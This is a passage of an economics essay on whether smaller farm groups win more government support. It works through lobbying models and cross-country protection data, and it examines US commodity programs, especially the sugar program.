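Multiplying by the number of members gives the group's total effort:

*n* × *a* = (*qV* / *c*)^(1/*b*) × *n*^(1 − 1/*b*).

When *b* is below 1, the exponent on *n* is negative, so a larger group makes less effort in total. When *b* equals 1, the exponent is zero and size makes no difference. When *b* is above 1, the exponent is positive, and a larger group makes more effort in total even though its members have to split the prize.

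Suppose the prize is $40 million, an hour of lobbying raises the chance of winning by 1 in 10,000, and the marginal cost of an hour is $10 × *a*^*b*. With 100 producers, each could win $400,000, so an hour of lobbying is worth $40 to the producer who does it. With 400 producers, each could win only $100,000, so an hour is worth $10. The last row of the table is for a fully shared prize, which gives every producer $400,000 however many there are.

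| Prize and cost of effort | Hours per member, 100 members | Total hours | Hours per member, 400 members | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, *b* = ½ | 16 | 1,600 | 1 | 400 |
| Split, *b* = 1 | 4 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Split, *b* = 2 | 2 | 200 | 1 | 400 |
| Fully shared, *b* = 1 | 4 | 400 | 4 | 1,600 |

When *b* is 2, cutting the stake to a quarter halves each member's effort, because the hours they drop are the most burdensome ones. Four times as many people working half as long make twice the total effort. When *b* is ½, the same cut reduces each member's effort to a sixteenth, so four times as many people make only a quarter of the total effort. With a fully shared prize, each member's stake doesn't shrink as the group grows, so total effort rises in proportion to the group's size.

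In the full model the effects have the same direction but are smaller, because a group that is already likely to win gains less from another hour. For a group with an even chance of winning, the exponent at *b* = 2 is about a third instead of a half.

Many policies combine both kinds of benefit. Esteban and Ray show that, for these policies, total effort rises with membership if *b* exceeds the fraction of each member's benefit that comes from the part split among members. Suppose a law would create a $10 million fund for growers and also a tariff worth $1,000 to each of them. With 5,000 growers, the fund is worth $2,000 each, or two-thirds of the total benefit. With 40,000 growers, it is worth $250 each, or one-fifth. If *b* is ½, adding growers reduces total effort in the smaller group and increases it in the larger one. So the paradox can be true of moderately sized groups and false of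 very large ones, which is roughly the reverse of how people usually apply it.

A larger group can also be more likely to win but worse off per person. In the table's third row, the 100 producers have a 2 percent chance at $400,000 each, worth about $8,000. The 400 producers have a 4 percent chance at $100,000 each, worth about $4,000. Esteban and Ray prove that members of larger groups always expect less when the prize is fully divided among them, and more when every member enjoys all of it. A "stronger" group could therefore be one that is more likely to win or one whose members expect more, and a shrinking group of farmers might become stronger in only one of these senses.

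### How fast effort gets harder

Whether *b* is above or below 1 depends partly on what people contribute. Each extra hour quickly becomes harder to give up because there are only 24 in a day. Each extra dollar does too if people have to cut back on necessities and can't borrow. For a firm that can borrow without limit at a fixed interest rate, each extra dollar costs the same, which is the case Olson had in mind when he subtracted costs from benefits. Esteban and Ray therefore expect large groups in fights over welfare or job training, where people with little money contribute time, and small groups in fights over tariffs and tax cuts.

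They also point out that rulers have long tried to divide their opponents, which would be a mistake if smaller groups were always more effective. This is suggestive, but dividing opponents can also work because the resulting groups fight each other.

A more serious problem is that the model assumes the first bit of effort is almost no burden, so everybody contributes something however little they have at stake. If the table's third row had 10,000 producers, each would work 12 minutes for an expected gain of 8 cents, and together they would put in 2,000 hours, ten times as much as the original 100 producers. In reality, finding out whom to write to is more trouble than 8 cents is worth. Even a small fixed burden of taking part would eliminate nearly all of this effort.

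### Enforcement by neighbors

Large groups do organize, and social pressure may be one reason. *Peer discipline and incentives within groups* (Levine and Modica, 2016) models a group whose members first agree that everyone should contribute and then check on each other. They punish anyone who seems to have shirked, for instance by shunning them. They can also punish members who don't check on their neighbors, which keeps the checking going. The process can be informal, and Levine and Modica compare it to gossip.

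Suppose a lobby asks each farmer for $100, and if everyone pays, each gets $300 in benefits. Without enforcement, a group of more than three would collect nothing, because each farmer would get back less than $100 from their own payment. Now suppose neighbors wrongly suspect 10 percent of those who paid and correctly suspect 60 percent of those who didn't. Not paying raises the risk of punishment by 50 percentage points, so in a large group the punishment has to cost a farmer about $200 to offset the $100 saved. Mistaken punishments will cost members an average of $20 each. If checking costs another $20 per farmer, each still comes out $160 ahead.

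These figures are the same for 5,000 farmers as for 500,000. If each farmer gains at least $140, enough to cover the dues and the $40 cost of enforcement, a group of any size can get everyone to pay. If each gains only $120, even a group of three is too large to do so. In this model, the gain per person therefore determines whether a large group can organize. If it can, total effort grows with membership because more people contribute.

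Levine and Modica use this to explain why farm support was similar in Canada and the European Union. Support was 16 percent of the value of farm output in Canada and 20 percent in the EU in 2010, according to OECD data. Farming made up about 2 percent of both economies, but the EU's economy was more than ten times as large. If only small groups could organize, European farmers should have received much less. This is fair evidence against the simplest version of the paradox, but weak evidence for social pressure. Becker's model and the politician-voter models also predict similar support where farmers are a similar share of the population. Support also varies so much among countries with few farmers that the similarity could be a coincidence.

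The most important assumption is that a neighbor can spot a shirker as easily in a large group as in a small one. Farmers in one district may know who turned up at a meeting, but they can't see who paid dues to an office in Washington. The failed strikes of the National Farmers Organization suggest that pressure among farmers has limits, although striking requires far more of them than paying dues. Also, once everyone has paid, the members would all prefer to call off the checking and punishment, and if they expect this, nobody fears being caught. The scheme therefore works only if members can meet easily enough to make the agreement but not so easily that they can meet again to cancel it.

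### The fixed cost of taking part

Social pressure could help taxpayers as well as farmers, so it doesn't explain why farmers win. Levine and Modica argue that the two sides are fighting over roughly the same amount of money, but each farmer has more at stake than each taxpayer. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had made a similar point about tariffs in 1906.

Levine gave a farm example in the Public Affairs Council's *How Small Lobby Groups Defeat Larger Rivals*. If taking part in lobbying takes a day's work each year, it isn't worthwhile for a taxpayer who would save half a day's wages, but it is for a farmer who gets a third of a year's income from subsidies. The taxpayer figure is about right for the United States, where the direct farm payments forecast for 2026 come to roughly $130 per American, less than most full-time workers earn in a day.

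On its own, though, the example leaves out the free-rider problem. A farmer who stays home saves a day's work and almost certainly still gets the subsidy. The example makes sense only if the farmers can enforce participation, so that the choice is between everyone lobbying and nobody lobbying.

*Size, fungibility, and the strength of lobbying organizations* (Levine and Modica, 2017) models a contest in which two groups lobby a politician over a transfer from one to the other. Their 2016 working paper explains the role of a fixed cost of organizing each member. Suppose that cost is $50, and there are 1 million farmers and 100 million taxpayers. Organizing the farmers costs $50 million, while organizing the taxpayers costs $5 billion. If the farmers ask for $5 billion, the taxpayers would have to spend as much on organizing as they could save, so they don't lobby. Each farmer gets $5,000 and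 each taxpayer loses $50.

The farmers have no reason to ask for more. If they asked for $10 billion, the taxpayers would be willing to organize and spend another $5 billion to stop the transfer. If the politician sides with whoever offers more, the farmers would have to outbid the taxpayers, and the extra lobbying would cost as much as the extra subsidy brought in. In the working paper, the small group likewise keeps its request just low enough that the large group doesn't organize.

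This gives a reason why support per farmer should rise as farmers become fewer. With 10 million farmers and 91 million taxpayers, farmers could ask for at most $4.55 billion, or $455 each, without provoking the taxpayers. With only 1 million farmers, the total would be hardly any larger, but each farmer would get eleven times as much. The explanation is close to Becker's because it depends mostly on how many people share the cost.

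The small group's advantage depends on the prize being fungible, meaning that the group can use the prize itself to pay for the effort to win it. A subsidy is fungible because farmers can pay lobbyists out of it, whereas a group seeking a civil right can spend only what its members already have. Levine and Modica find that the larger group wins a non-fungible prize if sharing doesn't use it up. If sharing does use it up, either group can win.

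### Price supports, quotas and fixed budgets

A fixed budget for farmers is a split prize, so total effort rises with the number of farmers only if *b* is above 1. That is unlikely when farmers contribute small cash dues. A household with the median farm income would feel a second $100 about as much as the first, which puts *b* close to zero. A large group with a constant cost and no enforcement is Olson's latent group, whose members give nothing. Time spent at meetings and protests might fit a higher *b*, but most farmers would have to be willing to take part in the first place.

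A marketing quota also fixes the total quantity that growers may sell. An import quota is a mixed case because it keeps foreign sugar out, but each new domestic grower still lowers the price for the others.

Esteban and Ray use a tariff as an example of a shared benefit, since a 10 percent tariff is worth the same to each producer regardless of how many there are. A price support works the same way if the government buys whatever doesn't sell. Treating these policies as shared benefits is reasonable when comparing two countries with farms of similar size, where more farmers means more output. It fits a decline in farm numbers within one country much less well. When farms merge and produce no more than before, fewer farmers share the same total, so each gains more from a tariff, as they would from a prize divided among them.

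The United States had about 3.6 times as many farms in 1935 as in 2022. If farmers had been lobbying for a prize of constant value through voluntary effort alone, then under the formula this decline would make their total effort 3.6 times as large if *b* is ½, leave it unchanged if *b* is 1, and cut it nearly in half if *b* is 2. Even if *b* is 2, each remaining farmer would have expected to gain from the decline, because each farmer's share of the prize would be 3.6 times as large, while the chance of winning it would fall by only about half. A lobby that collects its dues through insurance policies would probably have lost income, since it had fewer farmers to sell to. A group's influence also depends on the votes it can offer, which gives large groups an advantage. Bombardini and Trebbi (2007), in *Votes or Money?*, found that an interest group's campaign contributions to a member of Congress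 first rise and then fall as its share of the voters grows.

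## Whether support rose because farmers became fewer

By the early 1980s, protection for grains and meats in Japan averaged about 150 percent, three times the rate of the late 1950s, according to Anderson and Tyers. In Western Europe, average farm protection rose from 38 percent in 1956–57 to 62 percent in 1968–69. Farmers were leaving the land quickly in both places, so it was reasonable to suspect that their falling numbers had helped raise support. That explanation fits later figures less well, because from the late 1980s support fell in many rich countries while farm numbers kept falling.

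### Fifteen countries from 1955 to 1980

Two studies from 1986 gave statistical support to the suspicion. Masayoshi Honma and Yujiro Hayami compared 15 countries with one another and over time, and found the pattern Olson cited, in which protection rose as farmers' share of the population fell. Kym Anderson and Hayami also studied 15 industrial and industrializing countries. Paarlberg (1989), in *The Political Economy of American Agricultural Policy*, reports that indicators of urbanization and industrialization accounted for 70 percent of the differences in protection they found. The indicators included the ratio of land to labor and the productivity of farm workers compared with industrial workers. The two studies share an author and probably much of their data, so they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

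Anderson and Hayami drew on both main theories, arguing that farmers organize more easily as their numbers fall and that townspeople can bear the cost of support more easily as they become richer and more numerous. Both changes come with industrialization, so the 70 percent can't be divided between them.

Their main conclusion was about comparative advantage, which a country has in farming if it gives up less of other goods to produce food than other countries do. This depends heavily on land. Zietz and Valdés (1993), in *The Growth of Agricultural Protection*, put support for beef producers in 1982–87 at 6 percent of what they received in Australia, 9 percent in the United States, 43.5 percent in the European Community and 61.9 percent in Japan. For every thousand inhabitants, Australia had about 27,000 hectares of permanent pasture, the United States 1,009, the European Community 176 and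 Japan 5. Farmers were a small minority in all four, so their numbers explain little of the difference.

Paarlberg objected that starting in 1955 left out the depression and the Second World War, which did much to create farm protection. American policy after the war also fits badly with the idea that each departure from farming made the remaining farmers stronger. Between the early 1950s and 1968–72, the government cut its support prices for wheat, corn and cotton by roughly 60 percent after inflation. Even with direct payments included, the guaranteed return on a bushel of wheat fell by 40 to 50 percent. Over roughly the same period, the farm population dropped from 17 percent of Americans to 5 percent. These cuts don't necessarily mean that the rate of assistance fell, because market prices may have fallen as well.

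Support in Western Europe rose in bursts, especially in the 1930s and 1950s, while farming declined much more steadily. Anderson (2009), in *Political Economy of Distortions to Agricultural Incentives*, summarizes Swinnen's explanation that protection jumped when farmers had political influence, a crisis or a growing income gap drove them to use it, and opposition was weak. A shrinking farm population may have helped to weaken the opposition, but it doesn't explain the timing of the increases.

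### The World Bank's data

Anderson and colleagues had much more data, covering an average of 45 years for each of 82 countries. They report a regression that explains the relative rate of assistance using only income per person and arable land per person. Together these account for 59 percent of the variation in 2,336 annual observations. The share is 72 percent in Asia, 42 percent in high-income countries, 33 percent in Latin America and only 7 percent in Africa. Among high-income countries, having half as much arable land per person is associated with a relative rate about 21 percentage points higher.

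The equation does not include the number of farmers. Income may be a proxy for it, because farming's share of employment falls as countries get richer. But income could just as well be a proxy for cheaper food or better rural roads.

The relative rate also rises when a government cuts protection for manufacturers. Anderson attributes more than half of the increase in developing countries since the mid-1980s to such cuts, most of which were part of general trade reform. Farmers benefited, but the increase is poor evidence that their lobbies had become stronger.

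Some of the biggest changes took place in China and India, which still had hundreds of millions of people in farming. China's relative rate rose from −54 percent in the 1980s to 2 percent in the 2000s, and India's rose from −51 percent in the 1960s to zero in the 2000s. Stalin and Mao had taxed farmers heavily, but the Soviet Union under Leonid Brezhnev and most of communist Eastern Europe subsidized them in the 1970s and 1980s. Farmers in these states could not freely form lobbies, so easier organization is unlikely to explain the subsidies. Becker's theory explains them only slightly better, because taxpayers there also had few ways to resist.

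### Causes that move together

A regression can separate two causes only if one sometimes changes without the other. Suppose farmers fall from 50 to 5 percent of a country's population, food falls from 50 to 10 percent of household spending, and the rate of assistance rises from −20 to 70 percent. If all three change at a steady pace, assistance rises by 2 points for each point the farm share falls, or equivalently by 2.25 points for each point the food share falls. Either cause could account for the whole increase, or each for half of it, and the data would fit equally well. The two explanations give different predictions only if the shares move separately, as in a country where farmers leave but food remains a large share of spending.

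Income, comparative advantage, roads and telephones usually change along with these two, so the real problem is harder. Adding more countries that follow the same path doesn't solve it. The 2,336 observations also represent far fewer separate decisions, since members of the European Union share one farm policy and most policies change little from one year to the next.

When oil prices soared after 1973, export earnings pushed up the currencies of oil-exporting countries and made imported food cheaper, so their farmers faced much more competition. Mexico, Nigeria and Yemen raised farm protection to high levels, as Anderson and Tyers note, and Saudi Arabia's became extremely high. Competition from imports is the likelier cause, because rural schools and farm organizations are unlikely to have improved enough in a few years to explain the increase. Oil revenue may also have mattered, because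 it let governments pay for support without raising taxes, however many farmers there were.

### Studies that include the size of the group

Masters and Garcia (2009), in *Agricultural Price Distortion and Stabilization*, used the World Bank data to test several political theories, including the group-size paradox. They found that larger groups obtained more favorable policies, and concluded that the advantages of size outweighed any additional free riding. If so, farmers should have lost influence as their numbers fell, and their gains must have come from something else.

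This result is more of a problem for Olson than for Becker. Two million farmers in a country of 10 million and 20 million in a country of 100 million are the same share of the population. If the 20 million did better, that would contradict Olson's claim that larger groups are less able to get what they want, but not Becker's claim that support is easier to win when there are many other people per farmer to share the cost.

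Masters and Garcia also found results consistent with rational ignorance, which means that people don't bother to learn about a policy that costs them little. This favors the view that small groups benefit from being cheap to support. A third finding was that support was lower where population growth brought new people into farming. Masters and Garcia suggest that newcomers dilute the benefit established farmers would be lobbying for, an explanation much like Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's, so the finding may not show that farmers get more support because they are fewer.

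A study by Pushan Dutt and Devashish Mitra, which Anderson summarizes, seems to point the other way, since it found less support for farming where agricultural employment was higher. Anderson considers this consistent with a lobbying model, but Becker's model and the politician-voter models predict it too. The finding therefore doesn't show whether smaller farm populations received more support because they were easier to organize or because supporting them cost less.

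Elections affect whether farmers benefit from being numerous. Robert Bates and Steven Block found that in African countries without competition between parties, governments taxed farming more heavily where more of the population was rural. Where parties did compete, the rural majority had an advantage. Alessandro Olper, Jan Falkowski and Swinnen compared countries that became democracies with others over the same period, and found that democratization raised the relative rate of assistance. A return to autocracy had no such effect. Both studies suggest that farmers lose political influence when their share of the vote falls, at least in countries with real elections.

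News media offer another way to distinguish between the theories. If better communication mainly helped farmers organize, it should raise farm support everywhere. Olper and Swinnen instead expected mass media to help the larger group, because media companies provide more information to large audiences, so farmers would gain in poor countries and lose in rich ones. Anderson and colleagues report that Olper and Swinnen tested this on the World Bank data and found that mass media had a substantial effect on food policy. That fits the idea that farmers in rich countries benefit from other people's inattention, but it does not rule out Olson's argument about telephones and roads, which help farmers talk to each other rather than inform the public.

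### The fall in support after 1987

In the late 1980s, Anderson and Tyers expected protection to keep rising in countries that already had it, unless something checked it. They rejected the common view that farmers would lose influence as their numbers fell, and argued that this would not happen at least until the decline reached "some as yet unreached threshold." Their prediction soon proved wrong for rich countries.

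Anderson and colleagues report the nominal assistance coefficient, which is 1 plus the nominal rate of assistance written as a decimal. A value of 1 means no support, and 2.37 means that policy raised farmers' returns by 137 percent. The figures below are unweighted averages for high-income countries, so a small, heavily protected case counts as much as a large one.

| Year | Coefficient | World food prices |
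|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 1.46 | Before the spike |
| 1974 | 1.26 | Upward spike |
| 1976 | 1.61 | After the spike |
| 1984 | 1.77 | Before the slump |
| 1987 | 2.37 | Just after the slump of 1986 |
| 2005 | 1.41 | Before the spike |
| 2008 | 1.21 | Upward spike |
| 2009 | 1.19 | Just after the spike |

The comparison between 1987 and 2009 exaggerates the change in policy. Suppose a product cost $100 on the world market and policy kept its domestic price at $237. If the world price then doubled and the policy didn't change, the coefficient would fall from 2.37 to about 1.19. In practice, a little more than half of a change in world prices reached domestic markets within the first year, so a doubling would lower the coefficient to about 1.75. Prices probably also caused most of the increase between 1984 and 1987, because farm numbers can't have changed much in three years.

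Comparing 1984 with 2005 avoids the worst of the spikes. The coefficient still fell from 1.77 to 1.41, so the rate of assistance fell by nearly half. The effect of farm policy on trade shows no lasting increase either. In high-income countries, policy reduced farm trade by as much as a uniform trade tax of 31 percent in 1965–71 and 33 percent in 1989–2004.

A comparison within Western Europe gives better evidence of a change in policy, because countries there faced the same world prices. The European Union's relative rate averaged 77 percent in the 1980s but only 11 percent by 2005–10, while the rate in Western European countries outside the union barely fell. Farming was shrinking in both groups, so the number of farmers doesn't explain why support fell so much more in the union. Support is also unlikely to depend on a simple threshold in the number of farmers. Norway, Switzerland, Iceland,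 Japan and South Korea remained the strongest supporters of farming in 2005–10, though farmers were a small minority in all of them. Australia and New Zealand also had few farmers but removed nearly all their support. According to Anderson, farmers there accepted this because their governments linked it to even larger cuts in protection for manufacturing.

The European Union replaced some of its price support with decoupled payments, which these rates exclude. In 2013 the common farm policy still accounted for about 40 percent of the EU budget. The OECD's totals for 2022–24 can't extend the series for rich countries, because they also cover India and other developing countries.

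Support per farmer can also hold steady while the rate of assistance falls. If the number of farmers halved while their output stayed the same, a drop in the rate from 77 to 41 percent would still leave each farmer with slightly more support. Becker's argument concerns the subsidy to each farmer and the cost to each taxpayer, so the decline after 1987 refutes only the stronger claim that fewer farmers will reliably push up the rate of protection.

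### Counting farmers and payers separately

Most of these tests use farmers' share of the population or something that changes with it. A better test would count farmers and everyone else separately:

change in support per farmer = *a* × (percentage change in farmers) + *b* × (percentage change in everyone else) + effects of income, food spending, imports and communications.

As in the earlier comparison of two countries with equal numbers of farmers, *b* should be zero if support depends only on how easily farmers organize, and positive if it depends on the cost to each payer. If politicians mainly count votes, *b* should be negative. A regression that uses only the ratio of farmers to everyone else forces *a* and *b* to be equal and opposite, so it can't separate the effect of easier organization from the effect of a lower cost per payer.

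The value of *a* would be less informative because it could be negative even without any political response. When farms merge under an unchanged price support, support per farmer rises automatically.

Where cities grow through immigration, demand for food and perhaps food imports will also rise, so the best cases would be countries whose balance of food trade changed little. To test Olson's argument about communication, researchers could compare places that got rural telephones early with similar places that got them late, and check whether farm organizations gained members before support rose. Both tests should measure support by the tariffs and support prices that governments set, because the gap between domestic and world prices can change without any government decision.

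Commenting on Anderson and Tyers's paper, Honma suggested that free riding might explain differences in support between commodities better than it explains the treatment of farming as a whole, because free riding is a problem for organizations and farmers who grow different things may want different policies.

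## Which crops get support, and how many farmers grow them

Comparing crops within one country holds constant many of the causes that are hard to separate when comparing countries. Wheat growers and sugar growers in the same country, for example, have the same parliament and agriculture ministry, and their customers are equally rich. The comparison also suits Olson's argument better, because a single crop may have only a few thousand growers.

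Support varies widely across farm products within the same country. According to Anderson and colleagues, the standard deviation of rates of assistance across products in the 2000s was 31 percentage points within the United States and Canada and 124 points in Japan. The table gives their average nominal rates of assistance in percent.

| Product | High-income countries, 1965–84 | High-income countries, 1985–2010 | Developing countries, 1985–2009 |
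|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 137 | 352 | 1 |
| Sugar | 108 | 108 | 18 |
| Beef | 23 | 38 | 3 |
| Poultry | 25 | 25 | 12 |
| Wheat | 12 | 21 | 9 |
| Pork | 37 | 15 | −5 |
| Corn | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Cotton | 21 | 10 | −3 |
| Soybeans | 0 | 5 | −2 |

Rice gets the most support, which fits poorly with the idea that small groups win. The figure mostly reflects Japan, where rice has long been the most widely grown crop, with hundreds of thousands of growers. Rice is also a staple there, so by Becker's argument, buyers should resist support for it more than they would for a minor crop. Sugar fits both theories much better, since it has few growers in most rich countries and takes up little of a household's budget.

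### Seventeen American commodities

The best-known test within one country is Gardner's (1987) *Causes of U.S. Farm Commodity Programs*, which sought to explain why American price supports had protected some commodities more than others since the 1930s. Gardner assumed that the programs existed to redistribute income, and found that protection depended on both the cost to producers of generating political pressure, which is Olson's concern, and the deadweight cost of the transfer, which is Becker's.

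An earlier version of the study, which Gardner described in 1986, covered 17 commodities from 1910 to 1980, from beef cattle, milk and corn down to oats and wool. Sugar, cotton and tobacco had received high protection since 1933, and beef cattle low protection. Protection for milk and peanuts had risen more recently, while hogs and eggs had never had much. Four characteristics of the producers helped explain these differences: how many there were, how much each produced, how concentrated they were and how much the location of production shifted over time. Shifts in location may matter because growers who stay in the same districts for decades can build lasting organizations and keep the same representatives in Congress.

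To gauge deadweight cost, the study looked at how strongly supply and demand respond to price. Sweet potatoes, for example, don't need much specialized land, so a subsidy would bring in new growers and create large surpluses without making anyone much richer. Restricting output instead would also be wasteful, because buyers readily switch to other foods. Commodities with less responsive supply or demand received more protection, as Becker's theory predicts.

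Protection also rose when farm incomes fell, and a commodity received more of it when its market weakened relative to others. This fits the view that politicians help people who have fallen behind, though producers may also lobby harder in bad times.

The study left most of the variation in protection unexplained. The 1986 account lists the number of producers as a significant factor but does not give the direction or size of its effect, so it is weak support for the claim that crops with fewer producers get more protection. As with the World Bank's data, the number of yearly observations overstates the amount of evidence. The programs also affect who grows a crop. A tobacco quota, for example, limits entry, so a small number of growers could be partly a result of protection.

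Later research found similar patterns. Anderson and colleagues cite ample evidence that a commodity gets less support when consumers spend a larger share of their money on it, when its supply responds more to price, and when the country exports more of it. But Gardner wrote in 1989 that regressions of this kind were "suggestive but not as illuminating as one might hope," because it was often unclear why a variable mattered.

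### How the American sugar program works

Sugar growers are the standard example of a small group that gains at everyone else's expense. Cane and beets bring in less than 1 percent of American farmers' cash receipts, yet a 2017 government study found that sugar had by far the highest trade protection of any American good. *Sugar Program* (2023), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes how the protection works.

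The government lends sugar processors an amount per pound set by law, with their sugar as collateral. If this loan rate is 20 cents and sugar sells for 25 cents, the processor sells the sugar and repays the loan. If the price drops to 15 cents, the processor can keep the 20 cents and hand over the sugar instead. The loan rate therefore acts as a minimum price, and processors have to pass a proportional payment on to the farmers.

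Since 2002, the law has required the Department of Agriculture to avoid acquiring this sugar if possible, so that the program costs the government nothing. The department does this by keeping sugar scarce. A quota of foreign raw sugar may enter at a tariff of less than 1 cent a pound, and the tariff on anything above the quota is 15.36 cents a pound. Sugar that costs 18 cents a pound abroad would therefore cost more than 33 cents to import outside the quota. Separate agreements limit the amount and set minimum prices for sugar from Mexico, which supplies nearly half of all sugar imports. The government also limits how much sugar domestic processors may sell, although the overall limit can't be lower than 85 percent of expected consumption.

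In 2022, refined beet sugar sold for 52.3 cents a pound in the United States, and refined sugar sold for 24.2 cents on the world market. The gap overstates the program's effect, because the world price would rise if Americans bought more foreign sugar. The American Sugar Alliance, which represents the growers, argues that foreign subsidies distort the world price. This is reasonable, since many governments support sugar heavily, but it doesn't reduce what American buyers pay.

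### $100,000 a farm and a few dollars a person

GAO estimates that producers gain $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year, which averages roughly $100,000 to $190,000 for each of about 14,000 sugar farms. Sugar users lose $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion. Final consumers bear an average of about $3 to $10 of that per person, depending on how much of the cost food manufacturers pass on.

These figures are rough. They rely on studies from 2000, 2002 and 2020, and the gap between American and world prices was much larger in 2022 than in 2000. The calculation also assumes that processors pass all their gains on to farmers. The count of farms can overstate the number of growers, because someone who rents land from three landlords for a share of the crop counts as three farms. If that were typical, there would be fewer than 5,000 growers, and each would gain three times as much.

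Even 5,000 equal growers would be a large group in Olson's sense, but sugar growers are very unequal. The largest 1 percent of farms, about 140 of them, planted a quarter of the acreage in 2022. If gains are proportional to acreage, these farms gain an average of $2.5 million to $4.8 million a year each, and the others about $76,000 to $146,000. Cane was even more concentrated a generation ago. GAO's *Sugar Program* (1993) estimated that 17 farms received about 58 percent of the benefits to cane growers, or 3.4 percent each on average. By Olson's condition, a farm with that share would pay for a lobbying campaign alone if the campaign brought cane growers about 30 times its cost.

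The most important way in which sugar is "small" may be that it has so few processors. Only 13 received sales allotments in 2022, and at least 11 of these were farmers' cooperatives or belonged to families or companies that also owned sugar farms. Thirteen organizations can agree on a lobbying budget much more easily than thousands of growers can, and a cooperative can spend its members' money on politics without asking each of them for a contribution.

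Sugar has other political advantages. In 2022, farmers grew beets in at least 11 states and cane in three more, which together elect 28 senators. (Growers in Texas, one of the cane states, have since plowed up their crop, which the American Sugar Alliance blames on Mexico's failure to deliver irrigation water.) High sugar prices also made allies of corn growers and processors, who gained from the sugar program but aren't counted as sugar farmers. Gardner pointed out in 1986 that high-fructose corn syrup, which then cost 8 to 16 cents a pound to make, could not have competed with sugar at the world price of 3 cents.

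The sugar program fits Becker's prediction about deadweight cost less well. It causes an estimated net loss to the American economy of $780 million to $1.6 billion a year, or more than 50 cents for each dollar that producers gain. For the main grain, cotton, tobacco, peanut, wool and dairy programs of 1985, Gardner estimated a loss of $5 billion and a short-run gain to producers of $14 billion, or about 36 cents per dollar. The two estimates use different methods and years, but they provide no evidence that sugar growers succeeded because their form of support causes an unusually small loss per dollar gained.

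### The higher loan rates of 2025

In 2025, Congress raised the loan rate for raw cane sugar by about 22 percent, from 19.75 to 24 cents a pound, and the rate for refined beet sugar by about 29 percent, from about 25.4 to 32.77 cents. The industry celebrated this as a major victory, according to The Fence Post's *Sugar industry wins higher support prices, but faces other problems*. For most other crops, RFD-TV's *Producers look to receive new loan rates under the Big, Beautiful Bill* reports a rise of 10 percent.

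Sugar growers did not necessarily do better than other farmers. Loan rates matter less for corn and wheat, whose growers mainly rely on other payments that the same law increased. Sugar was also partly catching up, since the cane rate had risen only from 18 cents in 2008 to 19.75 cents in 2019, according to the statute reproduced by CustomsMobile. USDA called the 2025 change the first meaningful increase in 40 years. After inflation, 24 cents in 2025 was still worth less than 18 cents in 2008. It is odd that such a strong lobby let inflation erode its guaranteed price for so long, though growers had less reason to fight over it while import limits kept the market price higher.

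Sugar prices had been high enough since 2013 for processors to repay their loans, but prices fell in 2025. By the end of the year, refined beet sugar sold for only about 16 percent more than the new loan rate. Congress had raised this minimum price just as growers were becoming more likely to need it, which fits the view that governments help producers whose markets are weakening.

### Many corn growers and few chicken companies

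A small number of growers does not by itself explain which crops American farm policy supports. The farm numbers in this table are order-of-magnitude estimates, except for sugar.

| Product | American farms | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Peanuts | Thousands | Payments when prices or revenue fall, subsidized insurance |
| Sugar | About 14,000 | Import quota, minimum price |
| Cotton | Over 10,000 | Payments when prices or revenue fall, subsidized insurance |
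| Dairy | Tens of thousands | Import quotas, payments when milk is cheap relative to feed |
| Poultry | Tens of thousands, mostly under contract to a few dozen companies | No regular price support |
| Vegetables | Tens of thousands | No regular price support, some subsidized insurance |
| Wheat | Around 100,000 | Payments when prices or revenue fall, subsidized insurance |
| Corn | Hundreds of thousands | Payments when prices or revenue fall, subsidized insurance |

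Chicken is the clearest exception. A few dozen companies own the birds and pay farmers to raise them, so the industry should find it easy to organize, yet it has no program like the one for sugar. One reason may be that a subsidy wouldn't keep chicken prices high for long. Companies can build new barns almost anywhere, so production would soon increase, much as it would with sweet potatoes. American companies also export chicken, and an import quota does little for an industry that already sells abroad. The companies may use their influence to get other things, such as cheap feed or access to foreign markets. Chicken therefore shows that having few members is not enough to get price support, although the lack of support doesn't prove that the industry's lobby is weak.

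Corn and wheat are exceptions of the opposite kind. In 1982–84, federal deficiency payments came to about $2.5 billion for wheat, $1.5 billion for cotton and $1.3 billion for feed grains, mainly corn. These figures leave out most of the support from the payment-in-kind program that Gardner describes. The program idled about a fifth of American cropland in 1983 and gave farmers government-owned crops worth up to 80 percent of what they could have grown. Deficiency payments were still $6 billion a year in 1991–95, according to the Cato Institute's *Agricultural Relief Legislation*.

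Congress also improved the terms for these growers in 2025. One program guarantees a percentage of a crop's usual revenue per acre, and Ohio State University's *2025 Reconciliation Farm Bill* (2025) reports that the guarantee rose from 86 to 90 percent. The maximum payment rose from 10 to 12 percent of usual revenue. Suppose an acre of corn usually brings in $800. If revenue falls to $700, the farmer now gets $20 for each eligible acre instead of nothing. If it falls to $600, the farmer gets $96 instead of $80.

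Corn fits Olson's theory worse when we measure total support than when we measure support per farm or as a share of the crop's value. Suppose 300,000 growers produce a crop worth $60 billion and receive 10 percent support, while 14,000 growers produce a crop worth $2 billion and receive 100 percent. The larger group gets $6 billion and the smaller one $2 billion, but that is $20,000 per farm in the first group and about $143,000 in the second. The theory's main difficulty is that hundreds of thousands of growers, who should be a latent group, receive regular support at all.

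### Imports, processing plants and old laws

Crops that compete with imports get more support partly because a tariff or quota costs the treasury nothing, whereas helping exporters usually requires a subsidy. Anderson and colleagues add that producers who struggle to compete with imports have more to gain from lobbying than producers who do well in the market. Before the 1980s, about half of the sugar Americans ate came from abroad, so limiting imports was an easy way to raise the price.

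A comparison of sugar policies supports this. In 2021, government support provided 42 percent of sugar farmers' revenue in the United States and 54 percent in China, which both import much of their sugar, and none in Brazil, the largest exporter. But it provided only 9 percent in the European Union, where farmers grow the same beets and sell them to the same kind of factories, so the crop can't explain that difference. Crops can also get support without import competition. The United States supports wheat, corn and cotton, which it exports, and peanuts and tobacco were big exports when the government protected them with marketing quotas.

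A government that supports a price by buying up the surplus has to store it, which it can do for years with wheat but not with lettuce. Raw milk and sugar beets also spoil quickly, yet both are among the most protected farm products in rich countries. Unlike lettuce, they have to pass through a factory, which turns them into products that can be stored, such as butter, milk powder or sugar. Anderson and colleagues argue that this makes it cheap for governments to intervene, since they can deal with a few processors rather than thousands of farms. Enforcing a minimum price for vegetables that farmers sell at roadside stands would be much harder. But chicken also passes through a small number of plants and can be frozen, so processing makes support easier but doesn't explain why governments choose to provide it.

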